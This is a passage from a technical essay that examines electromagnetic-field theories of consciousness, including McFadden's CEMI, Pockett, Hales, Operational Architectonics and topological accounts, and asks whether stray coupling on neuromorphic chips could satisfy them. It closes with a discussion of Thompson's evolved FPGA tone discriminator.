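He also argues that synchrony should make no obvious difference to neurons unless a field is involved, since each neuron delivers the same information either way. The membrane equation from the first section suggests otherwise. Suppose two inputs each raise a leaky neuron's voltage by 1 millivolt, and the neuron's time constant is 10 milliseconds. If the inputs arrive together, the voltage rises by 2 millivolts. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, most of the first has leaked away before the second arrives, and the rise peaks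 at only about 1.14 millivolts. McFadden knows that neurons can detect coincidences like this, but he sees no reason why conscious processing should need this more than unconscious processing does. Even so, synchrony strengthens both the field and the effect of synapses, so its correlation with consciousness does not favour a field explanation over a synaptic one, or the reverse.

The usual objection to the fourth step is that the brain's own field is too weak. The ion channels that trigger spikes generally respond to changes of tens of millivolts, far more than the field produces. McFadden replies that less than a millivolt can affect a neuron that is already close to firing, and experiments on brain slices support him on this point. Critics also ask why everyday electromagnetic fields don't disturb people's thoughts. He answers that these fields don't have the right frequencies and strengths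 to couple with brain waves, whereas magnetic pulses from a coil near the head, which do affect neurons, can also affect thought. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of many theories, reports another reply, that the conductive fluid in the brain keeps external fields out.

Poom discusses older experiments in which researchers put insulating mica plates in animals' cortex to disrupt the field and saw little change in behaviour. He replies that the plates left deeper fields intact and that animals can behave normally without consciousness. The second reply makes the theory harder to test, because normal behaviour after the field is disrupted is no longer evidence against it.

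The step from fields that influence neurons to McFadden's theory is bigger than the "small step" he calls it. Synapses influence neurons much more strongly than fields do, and he does not think that synaptic transmission is conscious. Influence on firing therefore cannot be what makes the field conscious, and the case that the field is conscious has to rest mainly on its supposed unity.

### Awareness and agency

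Percy and colleagues draw two conditions from the theory. A system is minimally aware if its electromagnetic field encodes complex information. It also has agency, meaning it consciously influences what it does, if that field is strong enough to affect the system's activity. Percy and colleagues put this strength at 2–4 millivolts per millimetre in the brain. McFadden reserves the word "consciousness" for fields that meet both conditions, because he regards awareness as meaningless unless it can communicate.

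The conditions help answer another common objection, that the theory implies a toaster is conscious because it too has an electromagnetic field. McFadden replies that a toaster's field neither encodes complex computations nor has the power to communicate thoughts. However, *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* interprets him as holding that even the information in a single elementary particle is conscious, which would apparently commit him to panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature.

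The first condition is hard to apply because nobody has settled what complexity means here. Percy and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the variety of frequencies in a field and its entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Entropy alone would be a poor choice because random noise has high entropy. McFadden requires the field to encode representations of real objects, such as a face. A chip that recognises faces might easily meet this requirement. *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, McFadden's summary of his work, claims that the field around a circuit contains exactly the same information as the circuit. If so, a digital processor's field would also represent the face, and only the second condition could keep conventional computers from being conscious.

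### Why the brain's threshold does not work for chips

A voltage difference of 1 volt across 100 nanometres of insulator produces a field of 10 million volts per metre. The brain threshold of 2–4 millivolts per millimetre is the same as 2–4 volts per metre, so the chip's field is 2.5 to 5 million times stronger. A mere 0.4 microvolts across the same gap would reach the upper threshold. That is about a hundredth of the thermal noise on the BrainScaleS prototype's membrane capacitor. By field strength alone, practically every electronic device would qualify. (As before, figures that rest on assumed or combined values are calculations made here.)

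Every living cell would exceed the brain threshold if the field across its membrane counted. A typical neuron at rest has about 70 millivolts across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, which gives a field of 14 million volts per metre, and liver cells have fields of a similar size. The threshold therefore only makes sense for the field in the fluid between cells.

Measuring the field in a comparable place on a chip does not help much, because a field that is strong enough by the brain's standard can have almost no effect on a transistor. In the earlier example of substrate coupling, one logic gate injected 10 microamperes into the silicon for 100 picoseconds. At a distance of 50 micrometres, the field in the silicon would be about 130 volts per metre, more than 30 times the upper threshold. But this pulse would make a transistor carrying 1 nanoampere deliver only about a twentieth of an extra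 electron on average.

The threshold reflects how sensitive neurons are. In the slice experiments, a field of 5.86 millivolts per millimetre changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. If the effect scales in proportion to the field, 2–4 millivolts per millimetre would change the voltage by at most 0.17 to 0.34 millivolts, about 1 per cent of the 25 millivolts that a resting neuron needs to fire. One digital edge in the crosstalk example also moved the membrane by about 1 per cent of its working range, although the chip's field was far stronger.

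### A test that does not depend on the material

Percy and colleagues recognise that field strength alone would be a naive criterion. They propose a "system-neutral" reading, in which an investigator lists the components that influence a system's output and checks whether any field in the system affects at least one of them. They add that this kind of agency should come in degrees unless someone can justify a minimum. A very weak field might, for instance, trigger one neuron that is about to fire and have no effect on billions of others.

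Chips suit this test better than brains do, because engineers can simulate them in detail. An investigator could run one simulation with the stray capacitances between circuits and another that replaces them with capacitances to ground, so that each node's total capacitance stays the same. Any difference in the spikes would then come from the coupling. Percy and colleagues suggest feeding a machine's schematics into software that calculates electromagnetic fields, but a schematic omits the distances between wires, so an investigator studying stray coupling would also need the physical layout.

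In the earlier example, a 1-volt step on a digital wire makes a nearby membrane cross its threshold. This would be harmful if the wire carried neuron A's spikes, the membrane belonged to neuron B, and B's false spike made the network misclassify an image. Without the stray capacitance, B would not have spiked and the network would have classified the image correctly.

This defect satisfies the system-neutral reading because a field changed what a component did, which changed the output. The condition does not require the influence to be useful or intended.

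McFadden proposes that natural selection made neurons less sensitive to fields where interference did harm and more sensitive where it helped. In his account, the less sensitive circuits became the unconscious mind and the more sensitive ones became the conscious mind. Selection explains only which circuits survived, however. A new harmful interaction would involve the same physical process as a helpful one until selection removed it, so harm alone cannot make an interaction unconscious.

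A better reason to doubt that the defect matters is that B's false spike carries only the information that A fired, whereas McFadden requires integrated information that acts as a unit. But integration can also arise by accident. Suppose that two spike wires pass B's membrane, each with a capacitance of 0.3 femtofarads to it. One rising wire lifts the membrane by 2.9 millivolts, which is too little to make B fire, but two rising together lift it by 5.8 millivolts, which is enough. The defect then works as an AND gate that combines its inputs through an electric field, much like the one in McFadden's illustration.

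The accidental gate works only while B is between 2.9 and 5.8 millivolts below threshold, and a receiver a few micrometres further away would detect almost nothing. McFadden's gate works with a receiver anywhere in the field, and he envisages many such operations sharing one field. A defect could therefore satisfy the causal condition and perform a trivial kind of integration, but this is far simpler than a field that represents a face.

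An investigator could measure the degree of influence by counting changed spikes. In a network with feedback, though, one extra spike can alter many later ones, so a single crosstalk event might eventually change the whole pattern of activity. To count only direct effects, the investigator would have to give each neuron the same recorded inputs in both simulations.

### The transistor objection

The transistors on these chips are field-effect transistors. A voltage on the gate produces an electric field across a thin insulator, and this field controls the current underneath. Removing every field from a digital computer would stop all its transistors from working. Taken literally, the system-neutral reading would therefore imply that digital computers have agency, although Percy and colleagues rule out complex consciousness in them.

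McFadden's own statements have the same problem. In 2020 he predicted that "no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious", but no transistor computer works without fields. In his online summary, he predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious and that computers that compute through electromagnetic field interactions will be. A conventional computer falls under both predictions. In the same summary, he acknowledges that all electrical phenomena are sensitive to the surrounding field.

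This problem also arises in the brain. A voltage-gated ion channel resembles a transistor, since the field across the membrane controls the current through the channel. A spike travels along a nerve fibre because the voltage change at one patch of membrane opens channels in the next. *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness* argues that electromagnetism underlies everything in the nervous system, including the membrane voltages that neuroscientists record. If every such influence counted as field processing, so would the wired processing that McFadden calls unconscious. He therefore needs to explain what distinguishes ephaptic influence from the brain's other field effects before anyone can look for it on a chip.

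One answer is that ephaptic influence bypasses the normal connections. On a chip, those are the connections in the netlist, so this answer depends on what the designers intended, which should not matter to a physical theory. Another answer is that ephaptic influence needs no conducting contact between the circuits, but a transistor's gate also controls a current without conducting contact.

A more promising answer concerns the number of sources and receivers. Let x_i be the activity of source i, and a_ji the strength with which it affects receiver j through a field. The total effect on the receiver is roughly

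E_j = Σ_i a_ji · x_i

In a transistor, one gate controls one channel. Capacitive crosstalk adds influence from a few nearby wires. An ephaptic field combines contributions from many neurons and affects many neurons, including some that contribute to it. This fits McFadden's idea of a shared field with feedback. On a chip, the closest match is a disturbance in the silicon or in a shared supply line.

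However, synapses also add up many inputs, and the same formula could describe them. McFadden would say that the field's sum exists in space, whereas a neuron produces its sum in time. But a bit line on an analogue chip collects currents from many synapses, and its voltage reflects all of them along its whole length. The line usually has only one receiver, an amplifier, but if designers connected it to many neurons that both fed it and received its voltage, an ordinary wire would meet the proposed criterion. Unless McFadden can explain why the field of such a wire does not count, his theory may not need stray coupling.

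Digital computers also have shared supply lines, which many gates disturb at once. The disturbance slightly changes how fast other gates switch, but noise margins and the clock normally keep the resulting bits the same. Percy and colleagues attribute the exclusion of digital computers to damping and shielding. Noise margins seem the better explanation, because they prevent even a field that reaches a gate from changing the result, and a membrane node has no such margin.

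### Conventional computers and McFadden's hybrid machine

In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) observes that electronic engineers work hard to stop components from interfering with one another, whereas no engineers prevented interference between densely packed neurons as brains evolved. On his theory, conscious minds evolved from the kind of interaction that engineers have been removing, so his verdict on conventional computers does not depend on their speed or complexity.

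In the same paper he argues that general intelligence requires consciousness, and he takes computers' trouble with tasks such as interpreting poetry as a sign that they lack both. This goes further than McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, where he treats intelligence as something any suitable information-processing system can have. The earlier position is easier to defend, because a digital machine can become more capable without any change in how its fields affect its circuits. Percy and colleagues mention that people in a five-minute Turing test identified OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as human more often than they did an actual human.

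McFadden proposes a hybrid machine with three layers, though he calls the design "very sketchy". The first layer, made of digital logic and neural-network hardware, would run ordinary programs and generate structured fields. The second would process information through interference between electromagnetic waves, using components such as resonators and waveguides. The third would return the result to the logic through transistors or other detectors that respond to the surrounding field. Together, the layers would form a loop from circuits to field and back, like the one he describes in the brain.

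He admits that external signals could disturb the field layer, so the machine might need shielding and error correction. He also acknowledges that nobody has an established method for training such a system, and that it is unclear whether it would need a body to reason as people do. The theory is compatible with shielding around the whole machine. A metal case would protect the field inside, but shields between the components would break the loop.

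The hybrid would use fields differently from the brain. At 40 cycles per second, an electromagnetic wave in brain tissue has a wavelength of nearly 900 metres, so the fields inside a head add together without forming the peaks and troughs of a wave. Poom also notes that the brain's currents oscillate far too slowly to radiate energy. By contrast, a resonator 1 centimetre across would need frequencies of roughly 10 billion cycles per second. Stray coupling on a neuromorphic chip is more like the brain's field. Even at a billion cycles per second, the wavelength in silicon dioxide is about 15 centimetres, much longer than a typical chip, so the disturbances mostly add together.

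Percy and colleagues recommend watching neuromorphic computers under CEMI theory, along with several machines that compute with waves or light. The latter include programmable wave computers and coherent Ising machines, which use pulses of light to search for solutions to difficult problems. The field is the working medium in these machines, whereas neuromorphic computers compute mainly with currents and voltages in wires. Percy and colleagues give no separate argument for including neuromorphic computers.

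On a system-neutral reading of McFadden's theory, the field in a mixed-signal chip could influence the circuit. The chip's analogue neurons are sensitive to small disturbances, and a neuron close to threshold can turn such a disturbance into a spike that affects the rest of the network. McFadden relies on the same sensitivity in the brain. Fully digital neuromorphic chips lack it because they represent neurons as numbers, which noise margins protect from small disturbances. The sensitivity of analogue neurons does not establish that a mixed-signal chip has a field complex enough for awareness, since it does not show how much information a disturbance carries.

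## Theories based on the field's pattern, synchrony or topology

McFadden's CEMI theory requires a field that carries complex information and influences the circuit, but it specifies little about the field's form. Other field theories require the field to have a particular shape, parts that change together, or the right kind of boundary. Some of these theories do not require the field to influence the circuit, so a shield that stops one neuron from disturbing another may not matter under those theories.

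### One chip, with and without shields

A chip could have a grid of identical silicon neurons that all receive the same input, so that their membrane voltages climb from 0 to 1 volt and reset together. In one version, grounded metal surrounds each membrane node at the sides and above. In the other, the designers leave this metal out and adjust the capacitors so that every neuron still fires at the same times and only the fields differ.

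The shields do not remove the field. Suppose that two neighbouring nodes are 1 micrometre apart, both at 1 volt, with a thin grounded strip halfway between them. The voltage falls to zero over half a micrometre, which gives a field of 2 million volts per metre on each side of the strip. Without the strip, the two nodes have the same voltage and almost no field crosses the gap. Perfect synchrony also stops capacitive crosstalk between the nodes, because crosstalk needs a changing voltage difference. (As before, figures that rest on assumed values are calculations made here.)

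Higher up, the shields have the opposite effect. The unshielded nodes act like one large plate, whose field rises and falls with every cycle. If the neurons fired independently, their average voltage would hardly change, and the differences between neighbours would fade with height z in proportion to exp(−2πz/λ), where λ is the distance over which the pattern repeats. If the pattern repeats every 40 micrometres, about 4 per cent of the difference remains at a height of 20 micrometres. Synchrony therefore produces a far-reaching field on the unshielded chip, much as it does in the brain. The shielded chip also has strong fields, but each stays close to its node.

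### A layered pattern of charge

Susan Pockett identifies conscious experiences with three-dimensional patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposed that every conscious pattern must have a negative layer, a positive layer, a neutral layer and another positive layer, in that order from the surface of the cortex downwards. This layering is not sufficient for consciousness.

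The anatomy of the cortex's six layers of cells could produce this pattern. Signals that return to a sensory area from elsewhere in the cortex arrive mostly in layer 1, on the long parallel branches of pyramidal cells. Positive ions flow into these branches, which leaves the surrounding fluid negative, and flow out near the cell bodies above and below layer 4. Layer 4 stays neutral because its cells branch in all directions, so their contributions cancel. Signals from the senses reach layer 4 first and produce only a weak field. This would explain why awareness of a stimulus seems to depend on the return signals, which arrive roughly 100 milliseconds after the stimulus.

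Pockett chose the neutral layer because motor areas of the cortex lack layer 4, and she argues that people are not conscious of initiating their movements. She cites an experiment on patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made them feel an intention to move, or even believe that they had moved when they had not. When the motor and premotor areas were stimulated, the patients moved but denied it. The result fits her hypothesis, but motor and parietal areas also differ in their connections, so the missing layer may not explain it.

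Later recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys only partly matched the prediction. Pockett (2017), in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, reports that the first response was small and came from layer 4, as expected. But the larger response that followed was negative much further down than she had predicted, and positive only in the deepest layers, without the predicted upper positive layer. If the monkeys heard the sounds consciously, the exact pattern she predicted cannot be necessary for consciousness.

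Pockett also estimates a minimum strength of about 50 microvolts squared per hertz between 1 and 100 hertz, which amounts to a fluctuation of about 70 microvolts if spread evenly over that range. A membrane node that swings by a volt easily exceeds this minimum, but strength alone is not sufficient for consciousness, since dreamless sleep produces very large brain waves.

#### Does the field have to do anything?

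Pockett's theory does not require conscious fields to cause behaviour. These fields weaken with the cube of distance and practically vanish within a few millimetres, so most of them cannot reach the neurons that start movements. She once considered this a serious objection to her theory, but now answers it with experiments suggesting that people infer afterwards that they caused their actions.

Percy and colleagues treat the theory as epiphenomenal, meaning that consciousness has no effects. But Pockett says that a conscious field must act on the neurons that produced it, or nobody could report an experience. A field on a chip might therefore be conscious without affecting the circuit, but the chip could not report the experience.

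Pockett's proposed test resembles a grounded shield. Electrodes in a patient's auditory cortex would inject just enough current to hold the voltage outside the cells at zero while the patient listened for a click. If the synapses kept working but the patient no longer heard the click, she would take this as strong evidence that the field is the experience. By 2017 she had not found anywhere to run the experiment.

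Even that result could have another explanation, because cancelling the field would also remove any ephaptic coupling and might change which neurons fire. Pockett would check that the synapses were working normally, but she would also need to show that the spikes had stayed the same.

#### Building the pattern in hardware

According to Pockett, a correctly configured field is just as conscious in hardware as in a brain. An ordinary neuromorphic chip is unlikely to have such a field, because the positions of its wires and capacitors determine the field's shape. Synchrony strengthens the field but does not give it the layers she requires. It also removes sideways variation across the grid, which Pockett suggests distinguishes one experience from another within the same sense. Both versions of the synchronous chip therefore fail to meet her condition.

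A designer could build the layers deliberately from four stacked metal plates at −1, +1, 0 and +1 volts relative to a reference. The third plate would be at the same voltage as a grounded shield, so a shield would help to create the pattern in this design. But that plate would carry a negative charge because it sits between two positive plates. If the gaps are equal, the charges on the four plates are in the proportions −2, +3, −2 and +1, so the plates match Pockett's pattern in voltage but not in charge. She describes the pattern sometimes as charge and sometimes as voltage, and would have to choose one for hardware.

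Size may also matter. Human cortex is 1 to 4.5 millimetres thick, whereas the metal layers on a chip are only micrometres thick in total. It is unclear from the hypothesis whether a miniature copy would count.

Pockett suggests either copying the brain's anatomy in silicon, which she considers extremely complex, or crossing beams of radiation so that their interference creates a pattern of intensity. The beams seem unsuitable for a layered pattern, because intensity is never negative. The field in each beam changes sign, but it would have to reverse direction hundreds of billions of times a second to form details 1 millimetre apart.

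Stray coupling would add little under this theory. Pockett predicts that an external field with no spatial pattern leaves conscious experience unchanged, and she uses this to explain why household appliances do not affect it. By the same reasoning, a supply disturbance that shifted a whole chip equally would do no harm. But pulses from a nearby digital wire are stronger on one side of a circuit than the other, so they could distort a carefully built pattern.

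### Chips designed to have brain-like fields

Colin Hales takes the idea of reproducing the brain's field further by proposing chip materials whose electromagnetic fields have the same structure as those of neurons. Artificial neurons made from these materials would interact through their fields as real neurons do. *Neuromorphic Chips*, a mailing list post, quotes his proposal, and Hales also discusses such "neuromimetic" chips in an episode of the podcast Diamond Mind.

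*The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience* distinguishes neuromimetic chips from neuromorphic ones. A neuromorphic chip has the physics of a model of the brain, whether the model is analogue or digital. A neuromimetic chip is supposed to have an inorganic version of the brain's own signalling physics, including electric and magnetic fields that contribute to how it works. The paper predicts that a developed chip, at full scale, should produce signals like those that electrodes and magnetic sensors pick up from a human head.

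On this approach, accidental crosstalk is a poor substitute for ephaptic coupling. The field around a membrane node comes from the voltage on a capacitor, whereas a neuron's field comes from currents in the surrounding fluid. Removing the shields from a neuromorphic chip would let its fields spread further, but they would not have the form of a neuron's field. In a neuromimetic chip, however, shields between the artificial neurons would block an interaction the chip needs to function.

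Hales's approach tries to copy every feature of the brain's field, so it doesn't require deciding which ones matter. But a successful chip might not reveal which features were necessary.

### Synchronised local fields

Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts's theory, Operational Architectonics, places consciousness in the timing of many local fields. Groups of neurons briefly work together, and each group produces a local field that stays fairly stable for a while and then changes abruptly. Percy and colleagues put the stable periods at roughly 100 to 900 milliseconds, depending on the frequency band. In the theory, each stable period corresponds to a simple operation, and some of these operations have a simple felt quality.

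If the stable periods in several groups begin and end together, they form an "operational module", which corresponds to a more complex experience, such as seeing a whole object. Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and Neves (2009) explain in *Brain and Mind Operational Architectonics and Man-Made “Machine” Consciousness* that modules can synchronise to form larger ones or break up into simpler parts. A sequence of modules makes up the stream of consciousness.

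In this kind of synchrony, the groups in a module perform different operations but change operations at the same moments, so it differs from simultaneous spiking. A chip whose neurons all do the same thing therefore has at most one simple operation. To satisfy the theory, it would need several groups with different activity that switch to new activity at the same moments. Even then, it would lack the many levels of organisation that Fingelkurts and colleagues describe in the brain.

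With this change, the shields matter less than one might expect. Synapses or a common input can make the groups switch together, and shields do not affect that timing. Metal around a whole group leaves its local field intact. Metal around each neuron is more of a problem because it stops the neurons' fields from adding up to one field for the group.

Removing the shields might even do harm. If 10 per cent of the signal from group A reaches a probe beside group B, every abrupt change in A appears in the recording from B, even if B has done nothing. Scalp recordings have the same problem, because current spreads through the head to several electrodes. Fingelkurts and colleagues say their modelling shows that their method reflects the organisation of the cortex and not this spread. An investigator would have to show the same for a chip.

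#### Neuromorphic chips under the theory

Percy and colleagues consider both brain simulations with analogue neurons and networks of artificial oscillators to be candidates for consciousness under Operational Architectonics. Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and Neves (2012), in *“Machine” Consciousness and “Artificial” Thought*, are less enthusiastic about neuromorphic engineering. They describe it as copying the brain at a low level and argue that a conscious machine must reproduce the whole hierarchy of operations in the brain's electromagnetic field. Silicon neurons could be part of such a machine but would not be enough.

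It is also unclear whether the machine would need a real field. The 2012 paper aims to describe an architecture that a computing system could implement, and in which consciousness would then emerge by itself. The 2009 paper looks for an organisation that physically different systems can share. A functionalist could accept both aims. If the organisation alone matters, a digital computer might have it too, and stray coupling is relevant only where it changes the timing of the operations. Percy and colleagues take the theory to be about real fields, so they can use it to rule out complex consciousness in digital computers.

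The theory's numbers come from human brains, so Percy and colleagues suggest ways to adapt them to other devices. For example, one could look for stable periods that last longer than the slowest signal takes to cross the device, or for electromagnetic wavelengths short enough to form complex patterns inside it. The second suggestion would exclude the brain, whose electromagnetic waves are far longer than the head. Patterns in the brain's field come instead from the arrangement of its sources, as they do in most fields on a chip.

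The measure of synchrony is also a problem because it requires statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, which depends on how much data the investigator collects. A correlation of 0.1 between two signals is not significant with 100 independent samples (p ≈ 0.3), but it is with 1,000 (p ≈ 0.002). The test is acceptable for detecting a module, but passing it cannot be what makes the module conscious, since a longer recording does not change the brain or chip.

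### Shared resonance

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler presented their General Resonance Theory in a 2019 article, which *Frontiers Editorial* (2024) describes as the starting point for a collection on field theories. Closer To Truth, a website that catalogues theories of consciousness, describes the theory as combining electromagnetic fields and panpsychism through resonance. On this view, simple consciousness is everywhere, and shared resonance lets small conscious units combine into a larger one. A shield therefore could not remove all consciousness from a chip, although it might keep the parts separate.

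A standard equation for two weakly coupled oscillators shows what stray coupling could contribute:

dφ/dt = Δω − K · sin φ

Here φ is the difference in phase between the oscillators, Δω the difference between their natural frequencies and K the strength of the coupling. If Δω is no larger than K, the phase difference settles at a constant value and the oscillators run at the same rate. If Δω is larger than K, the phase difference keeps growing.

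If K is 1 per cent of the neurons' firing frequency, two neurons whose natural frequencies differ by 0.5 per cent will lock together, with one a twelfth of a cycle behind the other, but two that differ by 5 per cent will not. The membrane time constants of neurons on the BrainScaleS prototype still varied by 4.5 per cent after calibration, so coupling this weak would probably lock only a few well-matched pairs.

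A common input already gives the neurons in the synchronous chip the same rhythm, so they do not need stray coupling for that. But they may share the rhythm without influencing one another, as two clocks can show the same time. The shields make no difference if shared resonance requires only a common rhythm. If it also requires the parts to influence one another, a common input is not enough, and the unshielded chip has an advantage, at least when its neurons are slightly out of step. Signals through synapses could also provide that influence, unless Hunt and Schooler have a reason to count only what passes through the space between circuits.

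The theory is not yet precise enough to settle the question. Percy and colleagues rated its electromagnetic version on seven aspects and credited it with a specific mechanism for only one, how information enters consciousness. Its account of how simple experiences combine remains conceptual.

Resonance has a different role in Joachim Keppler's theory, which requires quantum coherence. Percy and colleagues explain that, for Keppler, a quantum system must resonate with the zero-point field, enter a coherent state and make the field around it more orderly. The zero-point field is the electromagnetic field in its lowest energy state, in which some fluctuation remains according to quantum theory. Stray coupling does not meet Keppler's condition, because it consists of ordinary changes in voltage. Thermal agitation is also a major obstacle. At room temperature, a field mode at 30 gigahertz, which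 Keppler considers an important frequency in the brain, contains about 200 quanta of thermal energy, compared with half a quantum of zero-point energy. Metal shields could still matter, because they change which modes can exist between them. Keppler has proposed enclosing small columns of cortex in perfectly conducting plates, which he expects to abolish the experience without affecting neural activity. Percy and colleagues look for early candidates in laboratories that couple light strongly to matter, rather than among neuromorphic chips.

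### Thresholds and background noise

Many field theories class a field as conscious if it stands out far enough from background noise. Operational Architectonics uses such a threshold to mark the start and end of an experience, and CEMI theory uses one to mark the edge of the conscious field. Percy and colleagues raise two objections to such thresholds and a third to those with a fixed value.

One objection is that a change in the surroundings could switch consciousness on or off while the system itself stayed the same. Suppose that consciousness requires a group of silicon neurons to produce a shared signal stronger than the surrounding digital noise. A group with a signal of 1 millivolt amid 2 millivolts of noise would not meet this requirement. Shields that cut the signal to 0.5 millivolts and the noise to 0.2 millivolts would allow the group to meet it, so suppressing stray coupling would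 help to make the chip conscious.

Field theorists, unlike other theorists, can reply that changing the noise changes the thing that is supposed to be conscious. Electric fields from different sources add up, so noise at the same place becomes part of the same field. This reply works less well for Pockett, who holds that a conscious pattern can survive on top of an external field.

Percy and colleagues also object that noise varies over time and from place to place, so a system near the threshold would repeatedly gain and lose consciousness. One part might be above the threshold while another was below it, even though the whole system was supposed to have a single experience. Proponents could average the noise over a longer period, but they would then have to justify the period they chose. They could also accept borderline consciousness, which may not be so strange, since people fall asleep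 gradually.

A fixed threshold, such as Pockett's minimum strength, does not depend on the background. But Percy and colleagues ask why one point on a continuous scale should matter when its neighbours do not, and what happens when noise obscures a field above the threshold. They would accept a threshold that marked a physical phase transition, as the freezing point of water does. They also acknowledge that enough experimental evidence could lead people to accept a threshold that nobody can explain.

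### Topological boundaries

Two members of that team, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, had already proposed a different way to draw the boundary, so the objections also support their theory. Their proposal uses topology, the mathematics of properties that survive stretching and bending but can change when something splits or joins. For example, a drop of water that stretches and breaks changes definitely from one piece to two. Percy and colleagues argue that a field can likewise split into separate regions or form vortices, and that these changes have exact boundaries that do not depend on an observer or an arbitrary threshold. This would explain why one person's experience does not merge with another's.

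Ordinary shields may make the coupling between two neurons negligible without separating their fields in the topological sense. A closed grounded box seems to separate them, because the static electric field inside does not continue through the metal. But a silicon neuron needs wires for its inputs, outputs and power, and each wire passes through an opening that, however small, connects the insulating space inside to the space outside. Magnetic fields also pass through thin metal. At 1 megahertz they penetrate about 66 micrometres into copper, and most wiring layers are around a micrometre thick or less.

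This is a problem for the theory as well as for the shields. A box with a pinhole and a box without one have almost identical fields, so it is hard to believe that the pinhole determines how many conscious beings there are. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy could answer that the relevant boundary lies in the shape of the field itself, not in the space that contains it.

Field lines, for example, run from higher to lower voltage. If two neighbouring nodes are both at 1 volt and everything around them is grounded, no line runs from one to the other. If one is at 1 volt and the other at 0, some lines can run between them if no shield is in the way. By this measure, perfect synchrony separates neurons instead of uniting them, and shielding makes no difference until their voltages differ.

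Noise could make this boundary unstable too. Thermal noise makes the voltages of two synchronised membrane nodes differ by tens of microvolts, and the sign of the difference keeps changing. Where the nodes face each other across a small gap, field lines might cross it in one direction, disappear, then cross in the other. The boundary would be exact at each moment but would keep changing. A topological theory therefore needs a feature that small disturbances cannot create or destroy.

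Percy and colleagues also require conscious topological structures to support or speed up computation, shape its results, and be available to the system itself as part of its control loops. They think standard analogue, neuromorphic and quantum computers would not typically meet these requirements, though they expect rapid progress.

Stray coupling could change a chip's results by causing a false spike, but it would rarely support the computation. The processor on BrainScaleS-2 gives that chip a form of self-monitoring, but it reads the membrane voltages of individual neurons. It would need to detect the shape of the field between the neurons to satisfy the last requirement.

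The table compares the theories, using the synchronous chip as the test case.

| Theory | Condition on the field | Must the field influence the circuit? | Effect of the shields | What stray coupling adds or spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered pattern (Pockett) | Negative, positive, neutral and positive layers, above a minimum strength | Not for experience, but locally for reporting it | The chip fails either way; a purpose-built design could use a shield as the neutral layer | Uniform shifts do nothing; uneven pulses could distort the pattern |
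| Brain-like fields (Hales) | The same structure as the fields of real neurons | Yes | The chip fails either way; shields would disrupt a neuromimetic chip | Gives a field of the wrong form |
| Operational Architectonics (Fingelkurts and colleagues) | Local fields that change together and form a hierarchy | Not as a basic condition | Timing survives; shields around single neurons break up a group's field | Can make separate groups appear synchronised |
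| General Resonance Theory (Hunt and Schooler) | Resonance shared between parts | Unclear | No effect if a common rhythm is enough | Could lock neurons that already fire at nearly the same rate |
| Topological boundaries (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy) | An exact boundary in the field's structure | Yes, by shaping the results | Openings for wires prevent complete separation | Could shape results, but rarely supports computation |
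| Zero-point field (Keppler) | Quantum-coherent coupling to the zero-point field | Yes, in Keppler's account of the brain | Can change the field's modes, but the chip lacks a coherent system | Adds nothing, because it is not quantum-coherent |

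## Circuits that come to depend on stray coupling

Stray coupling rarely helps a chip compute, because engineers design circuits to work without it. But a search that tests circuits on real hardware might use any physical effect that improves the result, including stray coupling. The best-known possible case is an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

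Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip whose circuits a user can rewire through software. The chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could apply a simple logical function to signals from its four neighbours and could also pass signals straight through. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set the functions and connections.

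The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to measure time, but the circuit had neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

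A computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, with high scorers more likely to become parents. Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was

F = (1/10) · |k₁ · S₁ − k₂ · S₁₀|

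where S₁ and S₁₀ are the output voltage added up over the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ ensured that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. Any difference in average output raised the score, so evolution could proceed by small steps. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had failed.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the best one seemed to do the task perfectly, apart from rare false spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000.

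At generation 220, part of the output rippled faster than the chip's logic could switch. Thompson concluded that the evolved circuits were not using the gates for logic. A gate is a high-gain amplifier whose output is normally at one of two extremes, but in a feedback loop it can take values in between. If the evolved gates were working at those values, the circuit had lost the protection of noise margins, and some of its nodes may have been as easy to disturb as the membrane node of a silicon neuron.

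### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wired path that could lead to the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on such a path. A program then clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing their function outputs at 0 or 1, and kept each clamp only if the score did not fall. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes. This process left a working circuit of 32 cells.

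Clamping some cells harmed performance even though they had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner caused only unwanted pulses or a slight delay, but clamping one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, although its function output was not connected to anything. Two active connections ran through that cell, so it may have been disturbing wires only a few micrometres away.

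Thompson thought that these cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, possibly through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The paper reports no test of either route. Both would be stray coupling, but only electromagnetic coupling would make the circuit an example of components that interact through the field between them. A third possible route, which Thompson does not mention, is the capacitance between a gate's input and its output. When the output switches, it pushes a little charge back onto the wire that feeds the gate, so a cell that leads nowhere could disturb the rest of the circuit by taking an input from it.

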